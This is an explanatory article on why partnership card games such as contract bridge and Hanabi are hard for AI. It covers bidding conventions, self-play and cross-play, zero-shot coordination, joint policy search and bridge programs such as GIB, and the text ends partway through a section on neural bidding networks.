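# Why partnership card games are hard for AI, and what that means for cooperation with humans

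## What happens in a bridge auction and in a game of Hanabi?

Contract bridge and Hanabi are card games in which partners hold different information and may share it only by making legal moves. In bridge, two pairs compete by bidding in an auction and then playing out the cards. In Hanabi, which the French designer Antoine Bauza published in 2010, two to five players work towards a shared score, and each can see everyone's cards except their own. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use both games to study cooperation. Unlike a chess program, a program that plays bridge or Hanabi needs an understanding with its partners, because partners give moves meanings that the rules don't specify. The same move can therefore be excellent with one partner and disastrous with another.

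### The bridge deal and the auction

In bridge, four players sit around a table, North and South against East and West. The dealer deals the whole pack, 13 cards each, and each player looks only at their own hand. After the auction, they play 13 tricks. In each trick, one player leads a card, and the others must each play a card of the same suit if they have one. The highest trump wins the trick or, if nobody played a trump, the highest card of the suit led.

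The auction settles which suit will be trumps, if any, and how many tricks one pair commits to winning. Players take turns making one of 38 calls: 35 bids, Pass, Double and Redouble. A bid names a level from one to seven and a denomination, which is one of the four suits or notrump. The level is the number of tricks above six, so a player who bids 4♥ offers to win ten tricks with hearts as trumps. Bids run from 1♣ to 7NT, and each must outrank the one before it, first by level and then by denomination, in the order clubs, diamonds, hearts, spades, notrump. Double and Redouble raise the stakes on the last bid. When three players in a row pass, the last bid becomes the contract. One member of the winning side, the declarer, then plays both that side's hands, while the partner's cards (the "dummy") lie face up on the table.

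Bridge scoring gives bonuses for bidding and making high contracts, so a pair may gain by bidding higher than it needs to win the auction. Suppose North and South can win exactly ten tricks with hearts as trumps. On the usual tournament scale, at the lower of its two bonus rates, they score 170 points if they stop in 2♥ and 420 if they bid 4♥, because a contract of ten tricks in hearts earns a "game" bonus. If they can win only nine tricks, 2♥ still earns 140, but 4♥ loses 50. Contracts for twelve or thirteen tricks carry larger bonuses. The pair therefore needs to know how many tricks the two hands can win together, but neither player can see both hands.

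This is why low bids make good messages. A strong pair has little wish to play in 2♣, so it loses little by giving the bid another meaning, and many higher bids remain available for the reply. In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding*, Lockhart, Burch and colleagues (2020) also trace this practice to the bonuses. They add that a player with a weak hand may jump to a high bid purely to leave the opponents less room to exchange information.

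### One auction in Standard American

Partners agree on a bidding system, a set of meanings for calls, before they play. Casual partners often use the Standard American Yellow Card, which the American Contract Bridge League (ACBL) devised in the 1980s for events where every pair had to use it. The aim was a simple method that would give two players a solid understanding once both had read the booklet describing it (ACBL, 2006).

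Take these two hands, and let East and West pass throughout.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Spades | K 7 | A 6 3 |
| Hearts | A Q 8 4 | K J 7 2 |
| Diamonds | K J 5 | Q 10 8 4 |
| Clubs | K 10 6 3 | 7 2 |

Players measure the strength of a hand by counting four points for an ace, three for a king, two for a queen and one for a jack. North has 16 points and South has 10. Partners with about 25 between them can usually make a game contract.

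North opens 1NT. In the version of the system described in Bridge Tips' *Standard American Yellow Card (SAYC)* (2012), that bid shows 15 to 17 points and a balanced hand, one without a very long or very short suit. It uses up five rungs of the ladder, the bid itself and the four below it, and leaves 30. South now knows that the partnership has between 25 and 27 points, enough for game, but not which game to choose. If North also has four hearts, the pair holds eight of the thirteen, and 4♥ is likely to be safer than a contract in notrump, since a player who runs out of a side suit can win the trick with a trump.

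South bids 2♣ to ask whether North has four cards in a major suit (hearts or spades). This is the Stayman convention, an artificial bid, meaning that it has nothing to do with the suit it names. South holds two small clubs and doesn't want clubs as trumps. In Georgia Tech Bridge Club's *Standard American Yellow Card*, North replies 2♦ with no four-card major, 2♥ with four hearts or four of each, and 2♠ with four spades. The question uses only one step of bidding room, but it means South can no longer bid 2♣ to suggest clubs as trumps. A responder with a weak hand and many clubs has to bid 2♠, another artificial bid, which requires North to bid 3♣. The pair then plays in clubs one level higher than it would have liked.

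North answers 2♥, skipping one bid and leaving 27. South now knows the partnership has eight hearts and jumps to 4♥. This uses up ten bids at once, but South has nothing more to ask. Everyone passes, and the contract is 4♥. Had North replied 2♦ or 2♠, South would have bid 3NT, which is also a game contract.

If North had never heard of Stayman and took 2♣ at face value, as an offer to play in clubs from a partner with a weak hand, North would pass. The pair would then play in a suit in which the opponents hold seven cards, and would miss the game bonus. Both players would have followed the rules and acted sensibly by their own understanding of the bid.

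A shared document reduces such gaps but doesn't eliminate them. Bridge Tips allows a player to open 1NT on a hand with five cards in a major, while Georgia Tech Bridge Club does not, so partners who had studied different versions of the "standard" card would draw slightly different conclusions from North's first call. According to Lockhart and colleagues, some expert partnerships keep hundreds of pages of notes, and their agreements can be detailed enough for one player to ask about a single card in the partner's hand.

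### How researchers score bidding

Much AI research on bridge covers only the auction. To score the final contract without playing the cards, researchers use the double-dummy result, which is the outcome of the deal if all four players saw every card and played perfectly. A computer can calculate this exactly. Lockhart and colleagues acknowledge that this method changes the game slightly. In real bridge, a pair that reveals more about its cards in the auction also helps its opponents during the play, and a double-dummy score ignores that disadvantage. Real players, who cannot see the hidden cards, also win more or fewer tricks than the double-dummy result on some deals. The difference is small on average, and Lockhart and colleagues cite a statistical study by a world-class player who found expert results close to double-dummy ones.

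Bidders are usually compared in International Match Points (IMPs), the scaled unit in which bridge players report score differences. Two tables play the same cards. If North and South stop in 2♥ at one table and bid 4♥ at the other, and take ten tricks at both, they score 170 and 420. The difference of 250 converts to 6 IMPs. A difference ten times as large converts to only 21, which keeps one extreme deal from dominating a match. If they had taken nine tricks, the pair in 2♥ would have finished 190 points ahead, which is 5 IMPs. Bidding 4♥ is therefore worth it whenever the chance of a tenth trick is better than 5 in 11, or about 45%. Much of a bidder's skill lies in judging such chances from a few calls.

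### The rules of Hanabi

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), which proposed Hanabi as a test for AI, describes the game as a kind of cooperative solitaire. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards, or four when four or five people play, facing outwards so that everyone except the owner can see them.

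On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or tries to play one. To give a hint, the player picks a teammate and a colour or rank, then points out every matching card in that teammate's hand, for example by saying "your first and third cards are red". The hint must be true and complete, so the teammate also learns that the other cards are not red. Each hint uses one of the team's eight information tokens, and each discard recovers one. If a played card is next in its colour's sequence, it goes on that colour's stack, and completing a stack also recovers a token. If it is not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. After playing or discarding, the player draws a new card.

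The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25. When the deck runs out, each player gets one last turn. A team that loses its third life scores zero under the published rules, although Bard and colleagues note that much of the earlier research gave such teams points for the cards they had already played. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* that some shuffles make 25 points impossible, however well the team plays.

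Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. The team wants to play 25 of the 50 cards, and the players still hold at least eight of the other 25 when the deck runs out, so they can discard at most 17, regaining one hint token each time. They also start with eight tokens and gain four from completing stacks (completing the fifth ends the game). A player needs to know both a card's colour and its rank to identify it fully, and the team has 25 cards to play. One hint can describe several cards, but Bard and colleagues conclude that the team still has too few tokens to give complete information about all 25.

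### A small hint with a large meaning

Players close the gap by inferring each other's intentions. In an example from Bard and colleagues, a player sees that a teammate holds a playable red 1 and a yellow 1 that can't be played yet. Pointing out "your 1s" would leave the teammate unsure which to play, so the player says only "this card is red".

The literal information in a move is what it conveys by the rules of the game alone, regardless of who made it or why. Suppose the teammate can see no other red card. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so on the literal information the card is playable with probability 0.3, and playing it when it isn't playable loses a life. Yet the teammate will probably play it, and be right to, because a player is unlikely to use a scarce token on a card that is of no use now. Another player holds a blue 1 that would have been well worth a hint, so the choice of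 the red card is even stronger evidence that it is playable. The teammate may also work out that the hint named a colour instead of a rank because there is probably another 1 in the hand that cannot be played yet.

A player's belief is its probability distribution over the cards it cannot see. How far the hint should move that belief depends on the partner's policy, the full rule by which the partner chooses a move in every situation. Let *a* be the probability that the partner would give this hint if the card were playable, and *b* the probability that the partner would give it if the card were not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the card is playable after the hint is

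0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*).

If the partner mostly points at playable cards, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1 for example, the chance is about 0.79. If the partner hints at random, *a* equals *b* and the chance stays at 0.3. If the partner uses colour hints mainly to warn against playing a card, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9 for example, the chance drops below 0.05. The hint and the cards are the same in all three cases, but the partner model, which is the player's estimate of the partner's policy, is different. A player with the wrong partner model will misread a true hint.

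Any other action can carry a message in the same way. Bellemare's *A Cooperative Benchmark* describes a player who deliberately discards a valuable red 2. A teammate who trusts that player's competence can conclude that the other red 2 must be in their own hand. Experienced players have built systems of agreements on such inferences.

### What makes a rule a convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of such rules in his book *Convention* (1969). In one of his examples, the sexton of the Old North Church in Boston signals to Paul Revere with one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea. The opposite code would have worked just as well, provided both men used it. In Lewis's account, a way of behaving in a recurring situation is a convention when nearly everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it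 as long as the others do. There must also be an alternative that they would have preferred to follow if the others had followed it. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

In a card game, a convention is a shared rule that gives a move a meaning beyond its direct effect, where another rule could have worked as well. Stayman fits this definition because nothing about clubs makes them suitable for asking about hearts, and a pair could agree to ask with 2♦ instead.

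The red hint is harder to classify. It is hardly arbitrary to expect a helpful partner not to waste tokens, and Bard and colleagues observe that complete beginners give and understand such hints in their first game. But "colour means play, rank means keep" would be a convention, since a team could reverse the two. Actual play mixes both kinds of inference, and it is often hard to tell whether a player is reasoning about a sensible partner or relying on an agreement. Bard and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using "conventions" more loosely, to mean the parts of a policy that depend on one another. They add that a program that learns by trial and error stores no list of conventions; people describe its play in those terms for convenience. They also note that once a team has a rule for when to give a signal, a player who receives none learns that the situation did not call for one.

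Lewis thought that a convention could arise from explicit agreement, from precedent, or because one option stands out to everybody. A program trained in self-play, with copies of itself, can build up precedent over millions of games. Dizdarević and colleagues describe the usual setup, in which one joint policy controls every player and training raises that policy's score. This process doesn't require signals to make sense to anyone else. Cross-play exposes this by pairing an agent with partners that were trained separately. Bellemare reports that when he and his colleagues mixed Hanabi agents from different training runs into new teams, agents that had scored well with their own copies lost their lives almost at once.

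### Where the two games differ

A Hanabi hint must be accurate, so even a stranger learns something reliable from it. In bridge, North's 1NT commits the pair to seven tricks if everyone passes, but South can't be certain of anything about North's cards from the rules alone. Almost everything South learned in the sample auction came from the partnership's bidding system.

In bridge, the opponents also hear every call. North and South share a score, which East and West want to be as low as possible. East and West can bid to take away the space North and South need to describe their hands. They can also double an artificial bid such as 2♣, commonly to show their own partner good clubs. The rules entitle them to know what North and South have agreed their calls mean, so a pair cannot gain by keeping its code secret. Hanabi is a common-payoff game, meaning that all players receive the same score.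 No opponent can overhear or interfere, so a team loses no points by adopting a code that no outsider could follow.

Both games limit how much partners can communicate. Bridge players cannot recover bidding room once they have used it, and the sample auction ended after ten calls, including passes. A Hanabi team can regain hint tokens by discarding, and its games run longer. The 1,858 two-player games between people that Dizdarević and colleagues released averaged about 65 turns. An attentive Hanabi player therefore has some time to notice that a partner's hints do not mean what they seemed to mean, though three mistakes end the game.

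Bridge partners have the clearer advantage in preparation, because they may discuss their system for as long as they like until a deal begins. Hanabi players can prepare too, and some study written guides or play for years with the same friends. But many play with strangers and have agreed on nothing. Bellemare writes that people in this position tend to take fewer risks and avoid the cleverest signals until a teammate uses one.

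## Why is playing with a partner harder to learn than playing against an opponent?

Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and two-player poker. Both are zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) explains that when self-play converges, it reaches a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no player can do better by changing only their own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that has learned one half of an equilibrium will average at least its equilibrium score against any opponent, but in Hanabi such an agent may score zero with its next partner.

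### Meeting an unfamiliar opponent

The reason is a short piece of algebra. Write *u*(*x*, *y*) for the first player's average score when the first player uses policy *x* and the second uses policy *y*. The second player's score is then −*u*(*x*, *y*). Policies may include random choices, such as how often to bluff. Suppose two separate training runs end in two equilibria, (*x*, *y*) and (*x*′, *y*′). Then

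*u*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *u*(*x*, *y*′) ≤ *u*(*x*′, *y*′) ≤ *u*(*x*′, *y*) ≤ *u*(*x*, *y*).

The first step holds because *y* is the second player's best reply to *x*, so any other reply leaves the first player with at least as much. The second holds because *x*′ is the first player's best reply to *y*′. The remaining two steps hold for the same reasons, with the runs swapped. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all four scores are equal, and *x* does as well against the stranger *y*′ as against the opponent it trained with. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 12*, derive this result differently and call such equilibria interchangeable. The first step holds for any *y*′, so *x* gets at least its guaranteed score even against an opponent who plays badly or strangely.

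This guarantee only sets a minimum result. A policy designed to exploit a weak opponent's mistakes may win more, and the argument doesn't apply to games with three or more competing sides. But the guarantee makes training much simpler. Lockhart and colleagues point out that if neither player can improve alone, both policies are already optimal, so a learning program need only consider changes to one player at a time.

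### Meeting an unfamiliar partner

In a common-payoff game, both players want *u* to be high. If *y* is the best reply to *x*, every other reply *y*′ gives the pair the same score or less, so *u*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x*, *y*′). This reverses the first inequality in the chain, and the argument no longer works. Nash (1950) noted in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that different equilibria need not be worth the same outside the two-player zero-sum case. Even when two equilibria are worth the same, the pair may do very badly if each player follows a different one.

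*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between playing against an opponent and playing with a partner, using two tiny games in which a program moves first and a person replies. In the zero-sum game, the program chooses the branch where it will get 3 points if the person replies well, but the person makes a mistake and the program gets 7. In the common-payoff game, the program chooses the branch where both will get 8 points if the person replies well, but the person makes a mistake and they both get 1, the lowest score in the game.

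Bridge is zero-sum between the two pairs, and partners share the same payoff. If we treat North and South as one player with a joint plan, an equilibrium plan would guarantee them a minimum expected score against any East and West. North would lose that guarantee if paired with a new South who didn't follow the plan.

Playing with a partner is less difficult in some cooperative games. Carroll and colleagues mention that teams of people and self-play agents had done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, and suggest that the agents' individual skill may explain it. An agent that aims and moves very well is useful to almost any teammate, whereas a bridge bid is useful only to a partner who knows how to interpret it.

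### Cat and Dog

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a game in which Alice and Bob share a score and each make one move. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a barrier and can't see it. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side, leave it off, remove the barrier and lose 5 points, or end the game and gain 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and gain half a point.

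| Alice | Bob | Shared score |
|---|---|---|
| Signals with the light | Guesses, using the same code | 10 |
| Signals with the light | Guesses, using the opposite code | −10 |
| Signals with the light | Declines to guess | 0.5 |
| Removes the barrier | Names the animal he sees | 5 |
| Ends the game | | 1 |

Using the light carries no penalty, so the best plan is to use it as a code. "On means cat, off means dog" scores 10 every time, and so does the reverse. Hu and colleagues trained ten agents separately by self-play, then paired the Alice from each run with the Bob from each run. About half the pairings scored 10 and the others scored −10. Every agent would have looked perfect if tested only with its own copy. Self-play also steers agents away from removing the barrier, which would have worked with any partner, because it scores only half as much as a shared code.

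Suppose that Bob always guesses, and let *p* be the chance that he and Alice share a code. Signalling then earns an average of

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

If the codes match half the time, the expected score is 0, the same as for a blind guess. Removing the barrier earns 5 for certain, so signalling is better only when *p* is greater than 3/4. A more cautious Bob makes little difference. If he thinks the two codes are equally likely, he should decline to guess and take the half point, but Alice would have scored more by ending the game herself.

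*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026), which gives such games to language models, treats removing the barrier as the best choice for partners who meet once and have agreed on nothing. It also describes a ten-round version, with levers in place of animals, where the safe choice earns 50 in total and gambling on a signal makes more sense. Two players who signal in the first round learn from the score whether their codes match. If the codes differ, Bob can adopt Alice's. The pair then earns 10 in each of the other nine rounds, finishing with 100 if their codes matched at first and 80 if they didn't. The plan fails if Alice switches to Bob's code at the same time.

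### One signal, several meanings

The calculation for the red hint in Hanabi was one case of a general rule, which Bob can also use to work out the animal from the light:

P(hand | move) ∝ P(move | hand, partner's policy) × P(hand).

Here P(hand) is the player's belief before the move, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The player works out the right-hand side for every possible hand, then scales the results to add up to 1. In Cat and Dog, the animal takes the place of the hand. If Alice's policy is to turn on the light only for cats, P(on | cat) is 1 and P(on | dog) is 0, so Bob is certain the animal is a cat when the light is on. Under the opposite policy, he is certain it is a dog. If Alice turns on the light whatever she sees, his belief stays at one half.

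If Bob doesn't know Alice's policy, he can average over the policies she might have. If he thinks the two codes are equally likely, then for either animal the lamp is as likely to be on as off, so it gives him no information. He can't learn her code by watching the lamp over many games unless he also sees the animals, because the lamp comes on half the time under both codes.

In Hanabi, self-play can produce codes much stranger than a colour hint that means "play this card". Carroll and colleagues cite agents that used "red" or "yellow" to show that the partner's newest card was playable, a code no person would understand straight away.

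In bridge, an opening bid of 2♥ used to show a very strong hand with hearts, but players now use it for a weak hand with many hearts, to leave their opponents less room to bid (Tian, Gong and Jiang, 2020, *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*). The weak version comes up more often, because a player holds between 5 and 10 points on 47% of deals and 20 or more on only 1.4%. But a partner who still followed the old meaning would keep bidding towards a twelve-trick contract that the pair could not make.

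A chess position has the same value however the players reached it. Tian and colleagues note that in a game with hidden cards, the value of a player's situation also depends on the policies that led to it, because they determine which hidden cards are likely. This is also true of poker, but an equilibrium poker policy keeps its guaranteed score even if the opponent bets with different hands than expected.

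### Improvements that take two

If a bridge player began opening 2♥ on weak hands without telling their partner, the pair would lose points, even if they would gain once both used the new meaning. The old meaning is then a local optimum, which means that neither player can improve the pair's results by changing alone, although they could by changing together. People solve this by agreeing on the new meaning before the game. A program that learns by adjusting one player at a time can get stuck on the old one.

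Tian and colleagues built a signalling game that shows how partners can get stuck with a code that neither can improve alone. A sender receives a number from 0 to 7 and transmits three binary digits. A receiver then names a number, and the pair scores 1 if it is correct. Any code that gives each number its own signal is perfect, and there are 8! = 40,320 of these. Suppose training produces a code that works for 0 to 6, but the sender uses 110 for both 6 and 7. The receiver answers 6 to 110, and would answer 0 to 111, which the sender never uses. The pair's average score is 7/8. If only the sender changes, using 111 for 7, the receiver answers 0 and the score stays the same. If only the receiver changes, answering 7 to 111, the score also stays the same, because the sender never sends that signal. The score rises to 1 only if both make these changes together.

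Counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind several strong poker programs, averaged 0.89 on this game over 1,000 runs. A standard form of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error, averaged 0.60. With seven digits and 128 numbers, counterfactual regret minimisation averaged 0.85 and reinforcement learning averaged 0.02.

Joint policy search, which Tian and colleagues propose as a remedy, tries out changes by both players in combination. It picks a decision by one player and an action to take there, then a decision by the partner that this action leads to, and so on to a fixed depth. It keeps the best combination if that raises the score. Replaying the whole game for every combination would be slow, so Tian and colleagues prove that the total gain is a sum over the situations where a policy has changed. Each situation contributes

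(new probability of reaching it) × (value after the new action − value before),

with both values calculated as though play would continue under the old policies.

In the example, the sender's change contributes nothing, since the old receiver would still get 7 wrong. The receiver's change applies when the number is 7 and the signal is 111. Under the sender's new policy, this happens with probability 1/8, and the new answer raises the value from 0 to 1, so the change contributes 1/8, exactly the amount the pair was missing. Counterfactual regret minimisation weights the receiver's change by the sender's old policy, under which the signal has probability zero, so it calculates no gain.

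In its exact form, joint policy search can never lower the score. Starting from solutions found by counterfactual regret minimisation, it reached a perfect 1.00 at every signal length Tian and colleagues tested. It did less well on a miniature version of bridge bidding with two suits, where it raised the average score on the largest version from 2.60 to 2.74, short of the best known policy's 2.89. The search takes larger steps than a method that changes one player's policy at a time, but it can still stop at a local optimum.

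Full bridge has too many situations to list, so Tian and colleagues sampled deals and searched over one turn each by the player, an opponent and the partner, with the opponent's policy held fixed. The proof that the score never falls doesn't cover this version, but the search still improved a self-play bidder more than searching over one player's actions did (0.66 IMPs a board versus 0.37, playing against ten separately trained agents). Neither larger networks nor extra training in predicting the partner's cards helped the original bidder. Having both partners try random new actions at the same time made the bidder worse, which suggests that changing both partners' actions at once helps only if the program evaluates the two changes together.

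However, the ten agents in that test were opponents, and joint search does not help with a new partner. If two pairs in the three-digit game each choose one of the 40,320 perfect codes at random and then swap receivers, each new pair will on average get one number in eight right, which is no better than guessing.

### Hidden cards and second-guessing

In bridge, updating beliefs takes a huge calculation even for a player who knows everyone's policy. The 39 unseen cards can be divided among the other three hands in 39!/(13!)³ ways, about 8 × 10¹⁶. Lockhart and colleagues give 6 × 10¹⁸, which is about 70 times too high, but either way there are far too many layouts for a program to check them all. They mention a search method for Hanabi that runs only when fewer than 10,000 hidden states remain possible. Tian and colleagues put the number of possible bridge auctions at 10⁴⁷.

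Lockhart and colleagues therefore use samples. Their program deals the unseen cards at random, then checks the deal against each call in the auction so far. At each check, it keeps the deal with a probability equal to the chance that the caller's policy would have made that call with those cards. Deals that survive the whole auction occur in the proportions the update formula requires. The program then tries a few candidate bids on the surviving deals, plays out the rest of each auction and compares the results. It may go through 100,000 random deals to choose one bid.

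The filter needs a policy for the partner, and Lockhart and colleagues had only an approximation when the partner was a person or another program. A partner who also searches is even harder to model. To predict that partner's bids exactly, the program would have to run the partner's search inside its own, and the partner's search would in turn need a model of the program. Lockhart and colleagues judged that even one search inside another would take too much computation.

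A player can also go wrong by considering too few levels of beliefs about beliefs. Lockhart and colleagues quote a warning from Matthew Ginsberg, who wrote the bridge program GIB. If the program's stored bidding rules are cautious, each player will expect caution from the partner and bid a little more boldly to compensate. When both do this, the pair bids too high. Lockhart and colleagues addressed this problem for agents that play with copies of themselves by training in rounds and updating the partner model along with the player's own policy.

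Hanabi players can also build one inference on top of another. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a player who has just received a "play this" hint does something else, and the partner concludes that the other action must be more urgent. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which people usually reasoned only a few steps this way, and fewer when they thought the others were inexperienced. Self-play doesn't limit the number of steps, so an agent may depend on a long series of inferences that its own copy always follows but a new partner doesn't.

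### What more computation can buy

Sampling more deals improves the estimate of the hidden cards, and searching further ahead finds better bids. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) measures the benefit in partnership bridge. A pair with search beat the same pair without it 60.1% of the time at a search budget of 100, and 72.5% at a budget of 800. At 1,600 the rate was 66.5%, though the five runs varied enough that the drop may be due to chance. Both partners always used the same program.

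More computation also helps with local optima by letting a program test more joint changes. But Tian and colleagues cite a proof by Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern that finding the best joint policy in common-payoff games with hidden information is NP-hard. No known method therefore stays fast on every such game as the games grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Lockhart and colleagues observe that search helps most when the policy it assumes for the partner is close to the real one. They tested their agents as partners for WBridge5, a program that had won the World Computer Bridge Championship six times. Extra search during the match added 0.20 IMPs a deal for an agent trained to partner an imitation of WBridge5, but only 0.01 for an agent trained to partner itself. Search uses the assumed policy to estimate the hidden hands, so a larger sample doesn't correct the errors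 that a wrong policy introduces.

Hayler and colleagues describe two versions of a game called Tiny Hanabi that differ in how many joint policies are optimal. Each of two players receives a card, the second player sees the first one's action before choosing, and the score depends on both cards and both actions. In the original version, only one joint policy earns the maximum of 10, so two agents with enough computing power to find it will understand each other even if they have never met. In the second version, the payoffs are changed so that swapping which action signals which card also earns 10, with a safe action worth 8. An agent can then find every optimal policy and still not know which one its partner uses.

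A person can solve Cat and Dog on paper, but Alice can't work out from the rules which code Bob has learned, because swapping "on" and "off" throughout the rules leaves the game unchanged. She has to watch him play or agree on a code with him beforehand. If she can do neither, she should give up the 5 points and remove the barrier.

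## How well do computers bid in bridge?

Most tests of bidding programs pair each program with a copy of itself, so they measure how well two copies can describe their hands to each other and choose a contract, not how well a program bids with an unfamiliar partner. The usual opponent is WBridge5, which uses a human-style bidding system. Since 2019 several programs that learned to bid have beaten it, the best by an average of 1.24 IMPs per deal. These wins don't clearly show how good the programs are, because WBridge5 is getting old and nobody tells it what their bids mean.

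### GIB and Borel search

Early bridge programs had a database of rules for what calls mean in various auctions, and looked for the bid whose description best matched their cards. Ginsberg (2011) reports in *GIB* that one commercial program, Meadowlark Bridge, had about 7,300 rules, and that another needed 40,000 lines of code for 2,500 rules. But the meanings overlap, so two or three bids may suit a hand about equally well.

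Chip Martel, a world champion, told Ginsberg that experts settle these close decisions by working out how the auction would probably continue after each bid and how the play would then go. Bridge players call this a Borel simulation, after the first player to describe it. GIB, which Ginsberg introduced in 1998, does it by computer, with about 3,000 rules:

1. It deals the unseen cards at random many times, keeping only deals that fit the auction so far. It first turns the calls into limits on each hand, such as the number of cards in a suit, and deals within those limits. It then discards any deal on which its own rules would have had a player bid differently.
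2. For each bid it is considering, and on each deal it has kept, it uses the rules to project the rest of the auction. If the rules suggest nothing for a player, that player passes. GIB then calculates the double-dummy result of the final contract.
3. It adds up the scores for each bid and makes the one with the highest total.

Suppose GIB's partner has bid 2♥, and GIB must choose between passing and raising to 4♥. On 60 of 100 sampled deals the pair can take ten tricks, and on the other 40 only nine. If everyone else passes in every projection, 4♥ averages 0.6 × 420 − 0.4 × 50 = 232 points. Passing averages 0.6 × 170 + 0.4 × 140 = 158, so GIB bids 4♥.

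### A hole in the rules

Ginsberg found that ordinary rule books tolerate mistakes fairly well, and that adding the search made GIB's bidding much less stable. One cause was the overcompensation described earlier, in which each partner expects the other to be cautious, but gaps in the database caused worse problems.

His example is 7♦, a bid that commits a pair to winning all thirteen tricks. Suppose the database has an error that makes it recommend a foolish response to the next player whenever someone bids 7♦. A program that only looks up its bids will hardly ever reach 7♦, so the error does little harm. But GIB simulates bidding 7♦ on its sampled deals, and in each simulation the opponents follow the faulty recommendation. The bid therefore scores well, and GIB makes it often. Real opponents don't make the same mistake, so GIB loses heavily.

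The same thing can happen to any search that depends on an imperfect model of the opponents. A bid may score well because the opponents have no good reply, or because the model misses a good reply they do have, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Ginsberg used three partial remedies. He watched for GIB's wilder bids and repaired the rules behind them, which was slow because the database was so large. He also had GIB treat a simulation result as suspect when the opponents did far worse than they would if they could see each other's cards, although a good obstructive bid produces the same sign. Finally, he restricted GIB to bids close to those its rules produced, because a small departure from the rules was more likely to come from better judgement than from a gap in the database.

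Lockhart and colleagues met the same problem some twenty years later, after replacing the rules in Borel search with neural networks. When their search assumed that the opponents would bid like a fixed imitation of WBridge5, it produced bidders that did well against the imitation but not against WBridge5 itself. They concluded that the search was exploiting weaknesses only the imitation had. They got better results when the simulated opponents used the latest version of the learner's own policy. If that policy has a foolish answer to 7♦, the search will keep bidding 7♦ during training until later searches find a better answer and the network learns it.

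GIB still bid better than its rivals. At the world computer championships of 1998 and 2000, programs bid 20 deals that experts had already bid, with the average expert result counting as zero. GIB scored +2 IMPs in the first contest and +9 in the second, while the runner-up scored −35 and −2. Ginsberg did not conclude that GIB bid like an expert. Results on a single deal have a standard deviation of about 5.5 IMPs, so a total over 20 deals has a standard deviation of 5.5 × √20, or about 25. GIB was also lucky that its rules covered most of the deals. Ginsberg writes that its bidding got drastically worse in situations the rules didn't cover.

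### A pair that invented its own system

People have to remember their bidding system, so its rules must be fairly simple, which leaves many hands ambiguous. Yeh and Lin (2016), in *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reasoned that a program doesn't have this limit, and trained a pair to develop a system without any human bidding knowledge. They simplified the task by making the opponents always pass and limiting the pair to five bids.

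They used a separate neural network for each turn in the auction. Each network took the player's 13 cards and the bids so far, and estimated for every possible bid by how many IMPs the final contract would fall short of the best one for the two hands. They calculated this shortfall by averaging the double-dummy scores over five random layouts of the opponents' cards.

An early bid can't be scored on its own because its value depends on what the partner does next. Q-learning, the standard method, rates a bid using the next network's estimate, so errors can build up from turn to turn. Yeh and Lin instead finished each auction with the best bids the networks had learned so far, and rated the bid by the loss from the resulting contract. With up to four bids, this reduced the average loss from 2.88 to 2.70 IMPs.

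Yeh and Lin also had to change how their program explored. Learning programs commonly make some random moves to discover better ones, but a random bid gives the partner false information. When 5% or more of the bids were random, the pair learned less well than with no deliberate exploration. Yeh and Lin got their best results by giving a bonus to bids the pair had seldom tried.

On 20,000 test deals, the best version's average cost of 2.70 IMPs compared with 3.00 for WBridge5. Its opening bids bore little resemblance to the Standard American system:

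| Opening | Yeh and Lin's program | Standard American |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0–10 points | 0–11 points |
| 1♣ | 11+ points | 12+ points, 3+ clubs |
| 1♦ | 10+ points, 5+ hearts | 12+ points, 3+ diamonds |
| 1♥ | 12+ points, 5+ spades | 12+ points, 5+ hearts |
| 1♠ | 16+ points, balanced | 12+ points, 5+ spades |
| 1NT | 12+ points, 6+ diamonds | 15–17 points, balanced |
| 2♥ | 18+ points, 5–6 spades | 5–11 points, 6+ hearts |

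This program's 1♥ opening showed spades, but a Standard American player would expect it to show hearts. The program also had nothing like the weak 2♥ opening, which is meant to obstruct opponents, because its opponents always passed.

The program's own partner could decode its bids fairly well. In a version that also had to estimate the partner's hand, one player bid twice with five spades and 5 points, and the other estimated 5.1 spades and 5.0 points. An estimate in another auction was less accurate, at 3.0 diamonds when the partner had five. Training the program to make these estimates made almost no difference to how well it bid.

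### Estimating the partner's cards

In real bridge, the opponents also bid, and the auctions are longer. In *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Rong, Qin and An found that more than 83% of the expert auctions they collected had over five calls. Their bidding program was the first based on deep neural networks to handle opponents' bids.

It consists of two networks. The estimation network takes a player's own cards and the auction so far, and gives the probability that the partner holds each of the 52 cards. The bidding network takes the same information plus those probabilities, and gives a probability for each of the 38 calls.

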